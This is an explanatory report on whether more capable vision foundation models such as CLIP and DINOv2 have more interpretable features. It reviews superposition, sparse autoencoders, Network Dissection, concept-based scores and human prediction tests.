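# Do more capable vision models have more interpretable features?

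## What counts as an interpretable feature and as a capable vision model?

A vision foundation model is a neural network that a developer trains once on a very large collection of images and others reuse for many tasks. Examples include CLIP from OpenAI, SigLIP from Google, and DINOv2 and DINOv3 from Meta. Researchers rank these models by capability, meaning their scores on benchmarks. These benchmarks measure how often a model picks the right category for a photograph, how well it outlines the objects in a scene, and how closely it follows a moving object through a video. Interpretability is how well a person can tell what patterns a network responds to internally. More capable models might be easier or harder to interpret, or the two properties might be unrelated.

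Someone choosing a model for a hospital has a practical reason to care whether more capable models are more interpretable. *UltraBench 2* (2026), a benchmark for medical ultrasound, includes four versions of DINOv3 as a strong general-purpose baseline. A score on such a benchmark gives the hospital an error rate, but it doesn't show whether the model responds to the lesion or to, say, a measuring mark that a technician left next to it. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) names clinical decision support and autonomous driving as settings where vision models are increasingly used and where users often need to know what a model is responding to. If interpretability rose with capability, the hospital could pick the highest-scoring model and get the more understandable one as well. Otherwise it has to measure interpretability separately, and perhaps give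 up some accuracy for it.

### From an image to units and features

The foundation models named above are mostly vision transformers. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced this design. The network first cuts the image into a grid of square patches. A 224 × 224 pixel image cut into 16 × 16 pixel patches gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches. (DINOv2 uses 14 × 14 pixel patches, which gives 256.) Each 16 × 16 patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values, and a learned linear map turns these into a vector of fixed length, called a token. In ViT-Base, a mid-sized version with 86 million parameters, the token also has 768 numbers, but this is a coincidence, because ViT-Base takes its vector length from the language model BERT.

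The network then adds a position embedding to each token to record where its patch came from, and puts an extra "class token" at the front of the sequence. In each of the twelve layers that follow, a self-attention step mixes information between tokens and a small two-layer network processes each token separately. The output is 197 vectors of 768 numbers each, which together are the model's representation of the image. The class token's vector represents the whole image, and each of the others represents one patch and the context that self-attention has mixed into it.

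A unit, or neuron, is one coordinate of a representation, such as number 412 of the 768. In convolutional networks, the older design that slides small filters across the image, researchers usually treat a whole channel as the unit. A channel is the map of one filter's responses at every location. A feature is a direction in the representation. If $w$ is a direction of length one and $x$ is a patch's vector, the feature's activation on that patch is the dot product $w \cdot x$. A unit is a feature whose $w$ has a 1 in one position and zeros everywhere else.

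In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered defining a feature as a property of the input that people can understand. They objected that a network might detect something real that nobody understands yet, such as a chemical structure that matters for protein folding. The definition would also be a problem for this report, because every feature would count as interpretable and we couldn't measure whether features are more interpretable in more capable models.

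Individual units deserve special attention when a layer applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately, as with the channels of a convolutional layer, because features then have some reason to line up with the coordinate axes. There is less reason to expect any single unit to mean something by itself in the running vector that a transformer's layers keep adding to. One could rotate that vector, undo the rotation in the weights that read from it, and have the same model with entirely different units.

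### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Even where features have a reason to line up with units, many units respond to several unrelated things. Suppose, for example, that a network with a two-unit representation stores "dog snout" as the direction $(0.7, 0.7)$ and "car wheel" as $(0.7, -0.7)$. Images of snouts and images of wheels both put 0.7 on unit 1, so the images that activate it most strongly include both dogs and cars.

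With two features and two units, a rotation of the axes would fix this. But if we add a third feature, "ear of corn", as $(-1, 0)$, no rotation can give each feature its own unit. The network can still read the features out by taking the dot product with each direction and setting negative results to zero. For corn alone, this gives the correct readings of 0 for snout, 0 for wheel and 1 for corn. When a snout and an ear of corn appear together, the two vectors partly cancel, and both readings are about 0.3 instead of 1. If such pairs are rare, the network gains a third feature with few errors.

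This is superposition, the storage of more features than a representation has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues produced it in very small networks that had to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the networks learned to represent only the two most important. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, they represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, they represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Spaces with more dimensions can hold far more features, because the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Large networks may also use superposition, but this is a hypothesis, and Elhage and colleagues say it is unclear which results from toy networks carry over to real ones.

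If the hypothesis holds, the thing to study is the set of stored directions, and someone has to find them. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that researchers train on the representations of the first. The variant that keeps a fixed number of features goes back to Makhzani and Frey (2013), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, developed it for language models under the name TopK. For an input vector $x$ it computes

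$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

The SAE subtracts a learned offset $b_{\text{pre}}$ from the input vector $x$, scores the result against every entry in a large dictionary, keeps the $k$ highest scores, and sets the rest to zero. It then rebuilds the vector as $\hat{x}$, a weighted sum of the $k$ corresponding dictionary directions, which are columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$. Training minimizes the squared error $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$ and learns the directions without labels for what they should mean. Because each reconstruction can use only $k$ directions, the dictionary has to contain directions that can rebuild typical vectors a few at a time.

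In the invented example, an image with both a snout and a wheel gives the vector $(1.4, 0)$. Someone looking at the individual units would see that unit 1 is strongly active and unit 2 is inactive. An SAE whose dictionary contains the three directions gives snout a score of 1, wheel 1 and corn −1.4. With $k = 2$, it keeps the two highest scores, snout and wheel, and reconstructs the vector exactly.

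Real dictionaries are much larger. Colin and colleagues trained their SAEs on the patch tokens of about 1.28 million images, with ten times as many dictionary entries as the representation has units, so 7,680 for a ViT-Base model. The rebuilt vector never exactly matches the original, and a small error doesn't guarantee sensible features. Gao and colleagues point out that an unlimited dictionary with $k = 1$ could rebuild everything perfectly by having an entry for every possible vector, but would be of no interest. An SAE's features therefore depend on both the vision model and the choices made in building the SAE.

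### Showing a person what a feature does

People can't interpret a direction in 768 dimensions directly, so researchers use pictures to represent it. The simplest way is to run the model over a large image collection and show the images on which the feature is most active. These are real photographs and easy to understand, but they come from the extreme end of the feature's range and usually have more than one thing in common. For example, if nine photographs all show dogs on grass, the feature could represent dogs, grass, or fur.

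A synthetic feature visualization does not depend on which images are in the collection. The researcher starts from an arbitrary image and repeatedly changes its pixels to raise the feature's activation. The results often look bizarre, and they depend on the settings used. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) note that earlier researchers had mostly tuned these settings for GoogLeNet, a convolutional network. Zimmermann and colleagues knew of no generally accepted method for vision transformers at the time.

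Heatmaps show where in an image the feature is active. One common method, RISE, covers random parts of the image many times, records the feature's activation each time, and colours each location by how high the activation was when that location stayed visible. This would show whether the feature responds to the dog or the grass. The map is an estimate, and a different method can give a somewhat different one. Colin and colleagues show a synthetic image, nine highly activating photographs and their nine heatmaps on one panel.

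### How developers train the models

Supervised vision transformers are the baseline. Each training image has a category label, and training adjusts the network until an output layer that reads the class token scores that category highest.

CLIP learns from 400 million image-text pairs (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). An image encoder and a text encoder each produce a vector, and training makes an image's vector more similar to its own caption's vector than to those of the other captions in the batch. SigLIP replaces this comparison across the batch with a loss that scores each image-text pair separately (Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues, *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, 2023). *BiCLIP* (2026) describes this as an independent yes-or-no classification of whether the text in each pair belongs to the image.

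*DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023) trains a vision model without labels or text. A "student" network learns to reproduce the output of a "teacher" network on a different crop of the same image, and to reproduce the teacher's output for patches hidden from the student. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. The training set holds 142 million curated images. The largest model has 1.1 billion parameters, and the smaller ones learn from it.

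DINOv3 applies the same approach at greater scale. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained a 6.7-billion-parameter model, mainly on 1.689 billion images they selected from public Instagram posts. They added a loss that keeps patch features local. They then distilled the model into smaller ones, including the ViT-Base version, with the large model as a fixed teacher.

### Scores for capability

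ImageNet top-1 accuracy measures classification as the percentage of test images for which the model scores the labelled category highest out of 1,000. DINOv2 and DINOv3 don't output categories, so researchers freeze the model and train a linear probe, a single linear layer that maps the model's representation to the categories. A high score then means that the representation contains category information that a linear layer can extract.

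In segmentation, the model assigns a category to every pixel, and the usual score is mean intersection over union (mIoU). Suppose a model marks 100 pixels as "dog", the true dog covers 80, and 60 pixels are in both. The intersection is 60, the union is 100 + 80 − 60 = 120, and the IoU for dogs is 0.5. The mIoU is the average IoU over all categories. A linear probe can again make the predictions, this time from the patch tokens. ADE20K is a common dataset for this task.

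Video tracking starts from a correct outline of each object in the first frame and carries the outlines through the rest of the video. Siméoni and colleagues train nothing for this task. An algorithm copies each label forward to the patches with the most similar representations. The score, $\mathcal{J}\&\mathcal{F}$, is the average of region similarity $\mathcal{J}$ and contour accuracy $\mathcal{F}$. $\mathcal{J}$ is the intersection over union of the predicted and true object. $\mathcal{F}$ measures how much of the predicted outline lies on the true outline and how much of the true outline the prediction recovers. A prediction that covers most of a cyclist but doesn't follow the cyclist's outline can get a decent $\mathcal{J}$ and a poor $\mathcal{F}$.

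### Correlation with one data point per model

To ask whether capability and interpretability go together, researchers give every model one number for each and compute a correlation coefficient. With capability scores $x_i$, interpretability scores $y_i$ and their averages $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$, Pearson's coefficient is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}.$$

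It is 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line, −1 if they lie on a falling one, and near 0 if there is no linear trend. Spearman's coefficient $\rho$ applies the same formula to ranks, so it depends only on the order of the models and one extreme score can't dominate it. Without ties it simplifies to

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)},$$

where $n$ is the number of models and $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks. Take six models in order of accuracy, and suppose their interpretability ranks are 2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5. Every difference is 1 or −1, the squares add up to 6, and $\rho = 1 - 36/210 \approx 0.83$. With six models $\rho$ can only move in steps of 2/35, or about 0.06.

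The $n$ in these formulas is the number of models. Collecting a hundred thousand answers from volunteers can make each model's interpretability score more precise, but a comparison of six models still has six data points. Comparing models also doesn't show whether, *within* a single model, the features that matter most for accuracy are easier to understand than the others.

### Labelled concepts or human predictions

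Capability has standard benchmarks. Interpretability doesn't, and the evidence on it rests on two rather different ideas of what to measure.

One way to measure interpretability is to compare a model's features with concepts that people have already labelled. Network Dissection (Bau et al., 2017) does this for the units of convolutional networks. It uses images in which people have marked the pixels where each concept appears, and measures how much the region where a unit is active overlaps with each concept's region. A unit matches a concept if the overlap exceeds a threshold, and a model's score is the number of units that match at least one concept. Once the images are labelled, a computer can score any number of models.

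The alternative is to test people. In the forced-choice test of Zimmermann and colleagues, a participant studies nine images that activate a unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly, then looks at two new images and picks the one that activates the unit more. The score is the share of correct answers, and guessing gives 0.5. In the tests of Colin and colleagues, participants look at the explanation panel and either click where they expect the feature to be active in a new image or write down what they think the feature represents.

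The two kinds of measure can disagree about the same feature. A unit that responds reliably to the bulging eyes of stingrays matches nothing if the list has no entry for them, though a person might easily predict its responses after seeing nine photographs. Conversely, a unit can overlap with "sky" enough to pass the threshold while also responding to blue cars and swimming pools, so a person who has learned "sky" will mispredict some of its responses. One model can therefore score higher than another on one kind of measure and lower on the other, even if neither measure is in error.

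## Do better models have more features that match labelled concepts?

More accurate models usually score higher on how well their representations match labelled concepts. The link is strong among models that differ a lot in quality, but it weakens or disappears among models of similar quality. Part of it probably arises because the concept lists used for scoring overlap with the categories in the accuracy tests.

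### How Network Dissection scores a unit

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) first merged five labelled image collections into one, called Broden. It covers scenes, objects, object parts, materials, textures and colours. Most labels mark individual pixels, but scene and texture labels apply to whole images.

For each unit $k$ of a convolutional network, Bau and colleagues record the activation at every location of every image and find the threshold $T_k$ that only 0.5% of these activations exceed. They enlarge the unit's activation map to the size of the image and mark the region $M_k(x)$ where it is above $T_k$. If $L_c(x)$ is the region that carries the label $c$, the match between unit and concept is the intersection over union, summed over the images:

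$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}.$$

A unit counts as a detector for $c$ if this exceeds 0.04. If several concepts pass, only the best one counts. The main score for a layer is the number of different concepts its units detect, called its number of unique detectors, so ten units that all detect dogs add only one.

The threshold is lenient enough that a unit can pass with four fifths of its active region outside the concept. If a concept covers 2% of the pixels, the unit's active region covers 0.5%, and the two overlap on 0.1%, the union is 2 + 0.5 − 0.1 = 2.4%. The IoU is then 0.1/2.4 ≈ 0.042, which passes. Bau and colleagues found that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the order of the networks.

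Human raters also checked the labels. They saw 15 highlighted image patches for each unit of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, and said whether a phrase described most of them. Among units that people had already found interpretable, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels in the last convolutional layer, compared with 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% of the automatic labels and 82% of the human ones. The automatic labels did worse there because Broden has few concepts that fit simple patterns.

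### More detectors in deeper networks

Among networks trained to classify images, ResNet had the most unique detectors, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Their accuracy on ImageNet follows roughly the same order. Training on photographs of places produced more detectors than training on ImageNet, perhaps because recognizing a kitchen or a street involves recognizing several objects in it.

Bau and colleagues also compared supervised and self-supervised training, using AlexNet or close variants of it throughout. The self-supervised networks were trained on tasks such as solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs or colouring grey images. They had many texture detectors but few object detectors. The supervised network trained on places had the most unique detectors overall. The colouring network had almost no colour detectors, because its input images were all grey. These tasks are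 much weaker forms of training than DINOv2's, so the result may not hold for current self-supervised models.

Bau and colleagues measured capability by training a linear classifier on each network's last convolutional layer to recognize 40 human actions. Networks with more unique object detectors tended to be more accurate. Bau and colleagues plotted this correlation but didn't give a coefficient. Supervised and self-supervised networks form separate clusters in the plot, so some of the correlation reflects the gap between the two kinds of training. The most accurate network was a ResNet trained on ImageNet, although the same architecture trained on places had more object detectors. The longer follow-up, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), concludes that interpretability is relevant to how well a representation generalizes.

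In two smaller experiments, however, the more accurate network had fewer detectors. Both started from an AlexNet trained on places. Adding batch normalization, which rescales a layer's activations during training, raised accuracy from 50.0% to 50.5% and considerably reduced the number of detectors. Tripling the last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 units, and replacing the layers after it with a simple average, lowered accuracy by 0.5 points and produced many more unique detectors. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, added few. These experiments show that the number of detectors can change a lot while accuracy hardly changes, but the differences in accuracy are too small to show a trade-off.

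### Rotating a representation

An argument from linear algebra shows that accuracy can't guarantee a match between units and concepts. Let $x$ be a representation and $Q$ a rotation, so that $Q^\top Q = I$, and replace $x$ by $x' = Qx$ for every image. A linear probe on the original computes $w^\top x + b$ for each category. On the rotated representation, use the weights $w' = Qw$:

$$w'^\top x' + b = (Qw)^\top (Qx) + b = w^\top Q^\top Q\, x + b = w^\top x + b.$$

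The new probe gives the same output on every image as the original probe. Conversely, any probe $w'$ on the rotated representation gives the same outputs as $Q^\top w'$ on the original, so the best achievable accuracy is the same for both representations. The usual penalty on large weights doesn't change this, since $\lVert Qw \rVert = \lVert w \rVert$.

The units do change, because unit $i$ of the rotated representation is $\sum_j Q_{ij} x_j$, a mixture of all the old units. Suppose a network has one unit for lamps and one for beds, so that lamps give $(1, 0)$ and beds give $(0, 1)$. After a rotation by 45 degrees, lamps give $(0.71, 0.71)$ and beds give $(-0.71, 0.71)$, so the second unit is equally active for both. A probe for lamps with the rotated weights $(0.71, 0.71)$ still outputs 1 for lamps and 0 for beds.

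Bau and colleagues rotated the representation formed by the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer. A random rotation reduced the number of unique detectors by 80%, and larger partial rotations removed more detectors than smaller ones. If interpretable concepts lay along most directions of the representation, the number should have stayed about the same. They concluded that accuracy neither guarantees interpretability nor requires it, and that researchers have to measure interpretability separately.

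This result shows only what is possible. Networks aren't normally rotated at random before use, and ordinary training might still produce better-aligned units in better networks. Batch normalization may have an effect similar to a rotation, which is how Bau and colleagues explain the batch-normalized network's low score. Rotation also preserves every feature as a direction, so the features are missed only when units are measured one at a time. There is less reason to measure single units in vision transformers.

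### Predicting clusters from concepts

*Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing* (Laina, Asano and Vedaldi, 2022) scores models without using units. It runs the ImageNet training images through a frozen model and sorts the resulting vectors into 1,000 clusters with K-means, which assigns each vector to the nearest cluster centre. It then tests how well the concepts in an image predict its cluster. If the concepts predict the cluster well, they can explain how the model groups images.

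Each image gets a long list of ones and zeros for the presence or absence of concepts. The list combines ImageNet's 1,000 human-labelled categories with the output of other classifiers for objects, scenes, materials, textures and a few further properties such as photographic style. A linear model predicts the image's cluster $m$ from this list $a$. It is a linear probe in reverse, since an ordinary probe predicts the label from the representation. The score is the mutual information

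$$I(m; a) = H(m) - H(m \mid a),$$

which is the uncertainty about the cluster minus the uncertainty that remains once the concepts are known. With 1,000 clusters of equal size, the first term is $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$. Laina and colleagues estimate the second from the linear model's prediction error (its cross-entropy) on images kept out of its training. This error can only overstate the remaining uncertainty, so the estimate can only be too low.

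A reverse probe can detect combinations of concepts that a linear probe misses. Suppose a model forms four tight clusters, for red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles, with the two red clusters at opposite corners. No straight line separates red from blue, so a linear probe for "red" does no better than chance. The reverse probe can still predict the cluster from the labels "red" and "square" together.

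Laina and colleagues compared more than 25 ResNet-50 models, nearly all of them self-supervised, and found a fairly strong correlation between this score and linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet. They don't report a coefficient, but Pearson's $r$ is about 0.94 when calculated from the scores they list for the self-supervised models (normalized mutual information, on a scale up to 100).

Most of this correlation comes from a few older and much weaker models. Among the eleven models with an accuracy of at least 73%, $r$ is about −0.2. This doesn't establish a negative link, because a narrow range of accuracies weakens a correlation and several of the eleven are versions of the same method. But accuracy was a poor guide for choosing among the best models. DINO (the predecessor of DINOv2) and SwAV shared the highest accuracy, 75.3%, and both scored just under 69. PCL-v2 scored about the same with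 an accuracy of 67.6%.

Longer training had mixed effects. Between 400 and 800 passes through the data, DeepCluster-v2 gained 0.9 points of accuracy but lost 1.4 points on the concept score. MoCo-v2 improved on both when trained for 800 passes instead of 200. Methods that use clustering during training had high concept scores for their accuracy, though the score is based on K-means and may favour them. Changing the architecture made a larger difference. DINO's concept score was 81.5 as a ViT-Base and 68.7 as a ResNet-50, although their accuracies differed by only 2.9 points.

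### Accuracy after translation into concepts

*Enhancing Pre-trained Representation Classifiability can Boost its Interpretability* (Shen, Qi and colleagues, 2025) makes the clearest claim of a positive link. Its Inherent Interpretability Score (IIS) measures how much of a model's accuracy remains when a classifier's only input is how strongly the representation matches each concept on a list.

Each concept $i$ becomes a vector $c_i$ in the model's representation space. For a visual concept, this is the average representation of some image patches. For a text concept, the language model GPT-3 suggests phrases that describe a category, CLIP scores how well each phrase fits each image, and Shen and colleagues choose $c_i$ so that $c_i \cdot x$ reproduces CLIP's score as closely as possible. An image then becomes a list of numbers $c_i \cdot x$, one per concept. They set a fraction $s$ of the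 list to zero, starting with the numbers closest to zero, and train a linear classifier on what remains. The accuracy retention rate is

$$\mathrm{ARR}(s) = \frac{\text{accuracy from the remaining concepts}}{\text{accuracy from the full representation}},$$

and the IIS is the area under this curve:

$$\mathrm{IIS} = \int_0^1 \mathrm{ARR}(s)\, ds.$$

If a model retained all its accuracy at $s = 0$, 90% of it at $s = 0.5$ and 40% at $s = 1$, falling in a straight line between these points, its IIS would be $0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.65 = 0.80$.

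Shen and colleagues computed IIS for 14 models trained on ImageNet labels: five ResNets, two vision transformers, four ConvNeXts (a newer convolutional design) and three Swin transformers (which apply self-attention within local windows). They report a positive correlation between IIS and accuracy for all four kinds of concept list they used on ImageNet, and for the text concepts on each of three other datasets.

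Shen and colleagues plot the correlation without giving a coefficient, but list some of the values. Across five sizes of ResNet, tested on a dataset of 200 bird species, accuracy rises from 63.4% to 68.0% and IIS from 0.695 to 0.780. Both measures rank the models in the same order, with $r \approx 0.99$. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern is less regular across different designs. For example, the smallest Swin transformer is more accurate than ViT-Base on ImageNet (81.5% against 80.6%) but retains less of its accuracy when its predictions go through concepts (96.6% against 97.4%). The effect is very small on HAM10000, a collection of skin-lesion photographs, where ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 score 0.912, 0.914 and 0.915.

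Only one model in the image comparisons, CLIP's ViT-Base encoder, is a foundation model of the kind this report is about. On the bird dataset, it had an accuracy of 80.6% and an IIS of 0.808, while the supervised ViT-Base had 75.9% and 0.764.

### Larger CLIP models and more specialized units

Madasu, Lal and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models*, compared six CLIP models by size, three from OpenAI and three from OpenCLIP, an open-source reimplementation. They studied attention heads, the parallel parts of a self-attention step that each mix information between tokens in their own way. For each head in the last four layers, the TextSpan algorithm picked the text descriptions that accounted for most of the variation in the head's output. ChatGPT then named the property the descriptions shared, such as "colours" or "locations".

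The entanglement score measures how often heads have the same property, and lower is better. The association score is the share of heads for which Madasu and colleagues judged by hand that at least three descriptions fit the head's property. The last four layers hold 48 heads in a base model (12 per layer) and 64 in a large one (16 per layer), and the association scores correspond to whole numbers of heads.

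| Model | Source | Entanglement | Association | Heads that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI | 0.437 | 0.437 | 21 of 48 |
| ViT-B/16 | OpenAI | 0.500 | 0.354 | 17 of 48 |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 0.359 | 0.453 | 29 of 64 |
| ViT-B/32 | OpenCLIP | 0.520 | 0.145 | 7 of 48 |
| ViT-B/16 | OpenCLIP | 0.541 | 0.166 | 8 of 48 |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenCLIP | 0.343 | 0.562 | 36 of 64 |

The large models have the best scores in both groups, and Madasu and colleagues conclude that larger CLIP models are generally more interpretable. The gap is wide for OpenCLIP but narrow for OpenAI on the association score, where 29 of the large model's 64 heads fit and 28 would fit at the smallest model's rate. The two base models in each group differ mainly in patch size (OpenCLIP's also differ in training data), and smaller patches usually make a model more accurate. Yet ViT-B/16, which has the smaller patches,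 has worse scores than ViT-B/32 in three of the four comparisons. Madasu and colleagues didn't compare the scores with accuracy, so this is evidence about size, and it comes from only two large models.

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern for the units of models trained on ImageNet. SemanticLens collects the images that activate a unit most, crops them to the relevant part, and passes the crops through a second model such as CLIP. The average of the resulting vectors represents the unit's meaning, and the alignment score is the similarity between this average and the vector for a phrase such as "curved horns". A unit is clear if its crops have similar vectors, and polysemantic (responding to several unrelated things) if the vectors form distinct groups.

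Dreyer and colleagues found that models with higher accuracy and more units per layer aligned better with the concepts people expect. These models also tended to have more specialized units. Accuracy and width changed together, so the study doesn't separate their effects. When Bau and colleagues widened AlexNet, the extra units added detectors without improving accuracy.

Dreyer and colleagues compared two versions of ResNet-50, one trained more extensively and more accurate than the other. The less accurate version used a unit for mop-like textures to recognize both mops and the Komondor, a dog with a corded white coat, while the more accurate version had a unit specific to the Komondor. The Komondor unit is closer to an ImageNet category, but a unit for things that look like mops is about as easy to understand.

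### Is the link built into the scores?

ImageNet accuracy depends on how well a representation separates 1,000 categories. If the concept list contains those categories or closely related ones, a representation that separates them well will tend to get a high concept score too. Accuracy and concept score would then be correlated partly because both measure the same category information.

The results of Laina and colleagues support this objection. Their supervised ResNet-50, which learned the ImageNet labels directly, scores 83.2, against 71.5 for the best self-supervised ResNet-50. They also measured how much the score rises when the list contains other concepts in addition to the ImageNet labels. For MoCo-v1, an early self-supervised method, ImageNet labels alone give 47.7. Scenes add 2.9 points, materials 2.9 and textures 1.0. For the much more accurate MoCo-v3, ImageNet labels alone give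 67.7, scenes add 0.3, materials add 0.2 and textures add nothing. Laina and colleagues conclude that better methods learn features that correlate more with ImageNet labels and less with other kinds of concept. (The increments would shrink somewhat in any case, since better ImageNet labels leave less for other concepts to explain.)

They also repeated the test on Places365, a collection of scene photographs, with ImageNet-trained models from four methods. DeepCluster-v2 again had the highest score and MoCo-v2 the lowest. The ranking is therefore not just a product of ImageNet's images, although four methods is a small sample.

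The objection applies less to Network Dissection, because it scores single units against Broden and measures accuracy on human actions. Broden's concepts still overlap somewhat with the action task, since an object such as a guitar or a bicycle often indicates the action. Bau and colleagues suggest that accuracy on a new task depends on whether the network's concepts suit that task. They also point out that their score misses units for concepts that Broden lacks. A better model might have more of these units.

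Shen and colleagues can partly answer this, because the IIS is a ratio and a more accurate model doesn't automatically get a higher score. Early in training, the IIS is high because accuracy with concepts and accuracy without them are both low. Shen and colleagues say that this doesn't affect its use on fully trained models. But it shows that a network that has learned almost nothing can have a high IIS, so the score alone can't establish that a representation is understandable. They also removed text concepts that were too similar to the category names. But GPT-3 had been asked for broader classes that include each category, and some remaining concepts are close to being categories. In one of their examples, the most important concept for recognizing a dowitcher, a kind of wading bird, is "a sandpiper".

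A more basic problem is that a classifier can retain accuracy without meaningful concepts. Let $C$ be the matrix whose columns are the concept vectors. If they span the whole representation space, then for any probe $w$ the weights $v = C^\top (C C^\top)^{-1} w$ give

$$v^\top (C^\top x) = w^\top (C C^\top)^{-1} C C^\top x = w^\top x.$$

With no concepts removed, the classifier can reproduce the original probe exactly, even with randomly chosen vectors. The test becomes demanding only as concepts are removed. The ImageNet text list has 4,751 concepts, so about 475 remain even when 90% are removed ($s = 0.9$), far more than a person could take in. At least that many remain over nine tenths of the range used to calculate the IIS. The lists of visual concepts have only 200 entries, but one of them consists of randomly selected image patches, and the positive correlation appears there too. This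 suggests that the correlation reflects how compactly a model stores category information, whether or not the concepts mean anything to people.

The CLIP comparison has a different overlap, because TextSpan finds descriptions by comparing image and text vectors, which CLIP is trained to align. If a larger model's heads are easier to describe, this may be because the model matches images with text more accurately. Evidence from within single models has a similar limitation. *Measuring Self-Supervised Representation Quality for Downstream Classification Using Discriminative Features* scores features by how well their heatmaps match the image regions that show a category's core attributes. The features that matter most for classification correlate strongly with these attributes, as expected if both depend on the category.

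Using a language model or image similarity instead of a fixed list avoids some of this, but such scores can disagree. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) compared DINO's raw representations with sparse autoencoder features on bird photographs. The raw representations scored higher on monosemanticity (how far a feature responds to a single thing) but lower on a measure in which the language model Gemma 4 explains each feature and uses the explanation to simulate the feature's activations. This held at every layer, and the two scores did not correlate.

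People did little in these comparisons beyond checking AlexNet's labels and the descriptions of CLIP's heads, and nobody had to predict how a feature would respond to a new image. Colin and colleagues tested people's understanding of six vision transformers directly and found no significant correlation between that understanding and the models' ImageNet accuracy.

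## Can people predict the neurons of better models more easily?

People don't find it easier to predict the units of more accurate vision models. In the largest human test, participants scored about 80% on models whose ImageNet accuracy ranged from roughly 60% to 85%. Researchers also ran an automated version of the test on 835 models, and the more accurate models scored somewhat lower. But people can sometimes pick the right answer in this test without knowing what a unit responds to, and single units may be the wrong thing to test.

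### One trial of the forced-choice test

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues introduced the test in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). They wanted to find out whether synthetic feature visualizations help people. They used GoogLeNet and treated each channel, averaged over all locations, as one unit.

Suppose a unit responds to feathers. The screen shows the nine strongly activating examples on one side and the nine weakly activating ones on the other, with the two new photographs between them, perhaps a parrot and a lorry. Participants choose the photograph they think activates the unit more by clicking a number from 1 to 3 next to it, which indicates their confidence. They then learn whether they were right. Nobody tells them that the unit responds to feathers, and they don't have to describe the pattern.

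The test therefore doesn't require a definition of an understandable feature. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) measure interpretability by human judgment because, they argue, nobody can give necessary and sufficient conditions for many everyday categories.

In Borowski and colleagues' first experiment, ten people scored 92% with photographs as examples, 82% with synthetic images, and close to chance without examples. In a second experiment with 23 people, laypeople and people who knew convolutional networks did not differ significantly, so later researchers could recruit from the general public. The number of examples mattered more than expertise, and people scored 73% when they saw one strongly activating photograph instead of all eighteen examples.

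Borowski and colleagues chose the two new photographs from the extreme ends of each unit's activation range to find out how well people could do at best. They said they were often surprised when participants chose correctly, and could not explain how the participants had done it. Three participants said that the weakly activating examples had been important to their decisions.

### Nine models from GoogLeNet to CLIP

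There were reasons to expect larger models to do better on this test. A network with more units has less need for superposition. Models trained on more data also make decisions more like people's, perhaps because both rely on the same things in the image.

Zimmermann and colleagues tested this with nine models. The oldest and smallest was GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, and the largest was ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Four were versions of ResNet-50, including the standard model, a wider one, one trained to withstand small deliberate changes to the pixels, and one trained with CLIP. The others were DenseNet-201, a supervised ViT-B/32 and a CLIP ViT-B/32. The CLIP models learned from 400 million captioned images, and their supervised counterparts from about one million ImageNet photographs.

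Zimmermann and colleagues drew 84 units at random from each model, choosing the layer first so that later layers, which usually have more units, didn't dominate. At least 63 crowd workers per model each completed 40 trials, which gives at least 2,520 answers per model, or 30 per unit. The full dataset has 133,310 responses on 767 units, from more than 1,900 people. The analysis uses only the roughly 76,000 responses that passed all the quality checks.

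All nine models scored about 80% with photographs as examples, and most of the differences between them were not statistically significant. The scores showed no dependence on ImageNet accuracy or on a measure of how closely a model's decisions resemble people's. ConvNeXt and the vision transformers scored lower than GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old at the time.

Zimmermann and colleagues designed their study to detect differences of at least ten percentage points, which they considered large enough to matter in practice, so their null result doesn't rule out a difference of two or three points between models. They also averaged over layers. In the two CLIP models, later layers were clearly more interpretable than early ones, while the same architectures trained on ImageNet showed much weaker trends. Pretraining on a large dataset may therefore make later layers easier to understand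 and early layers harder, which an average would hide. This matters because people who reuse a foundation model usually take its output from the last layers.

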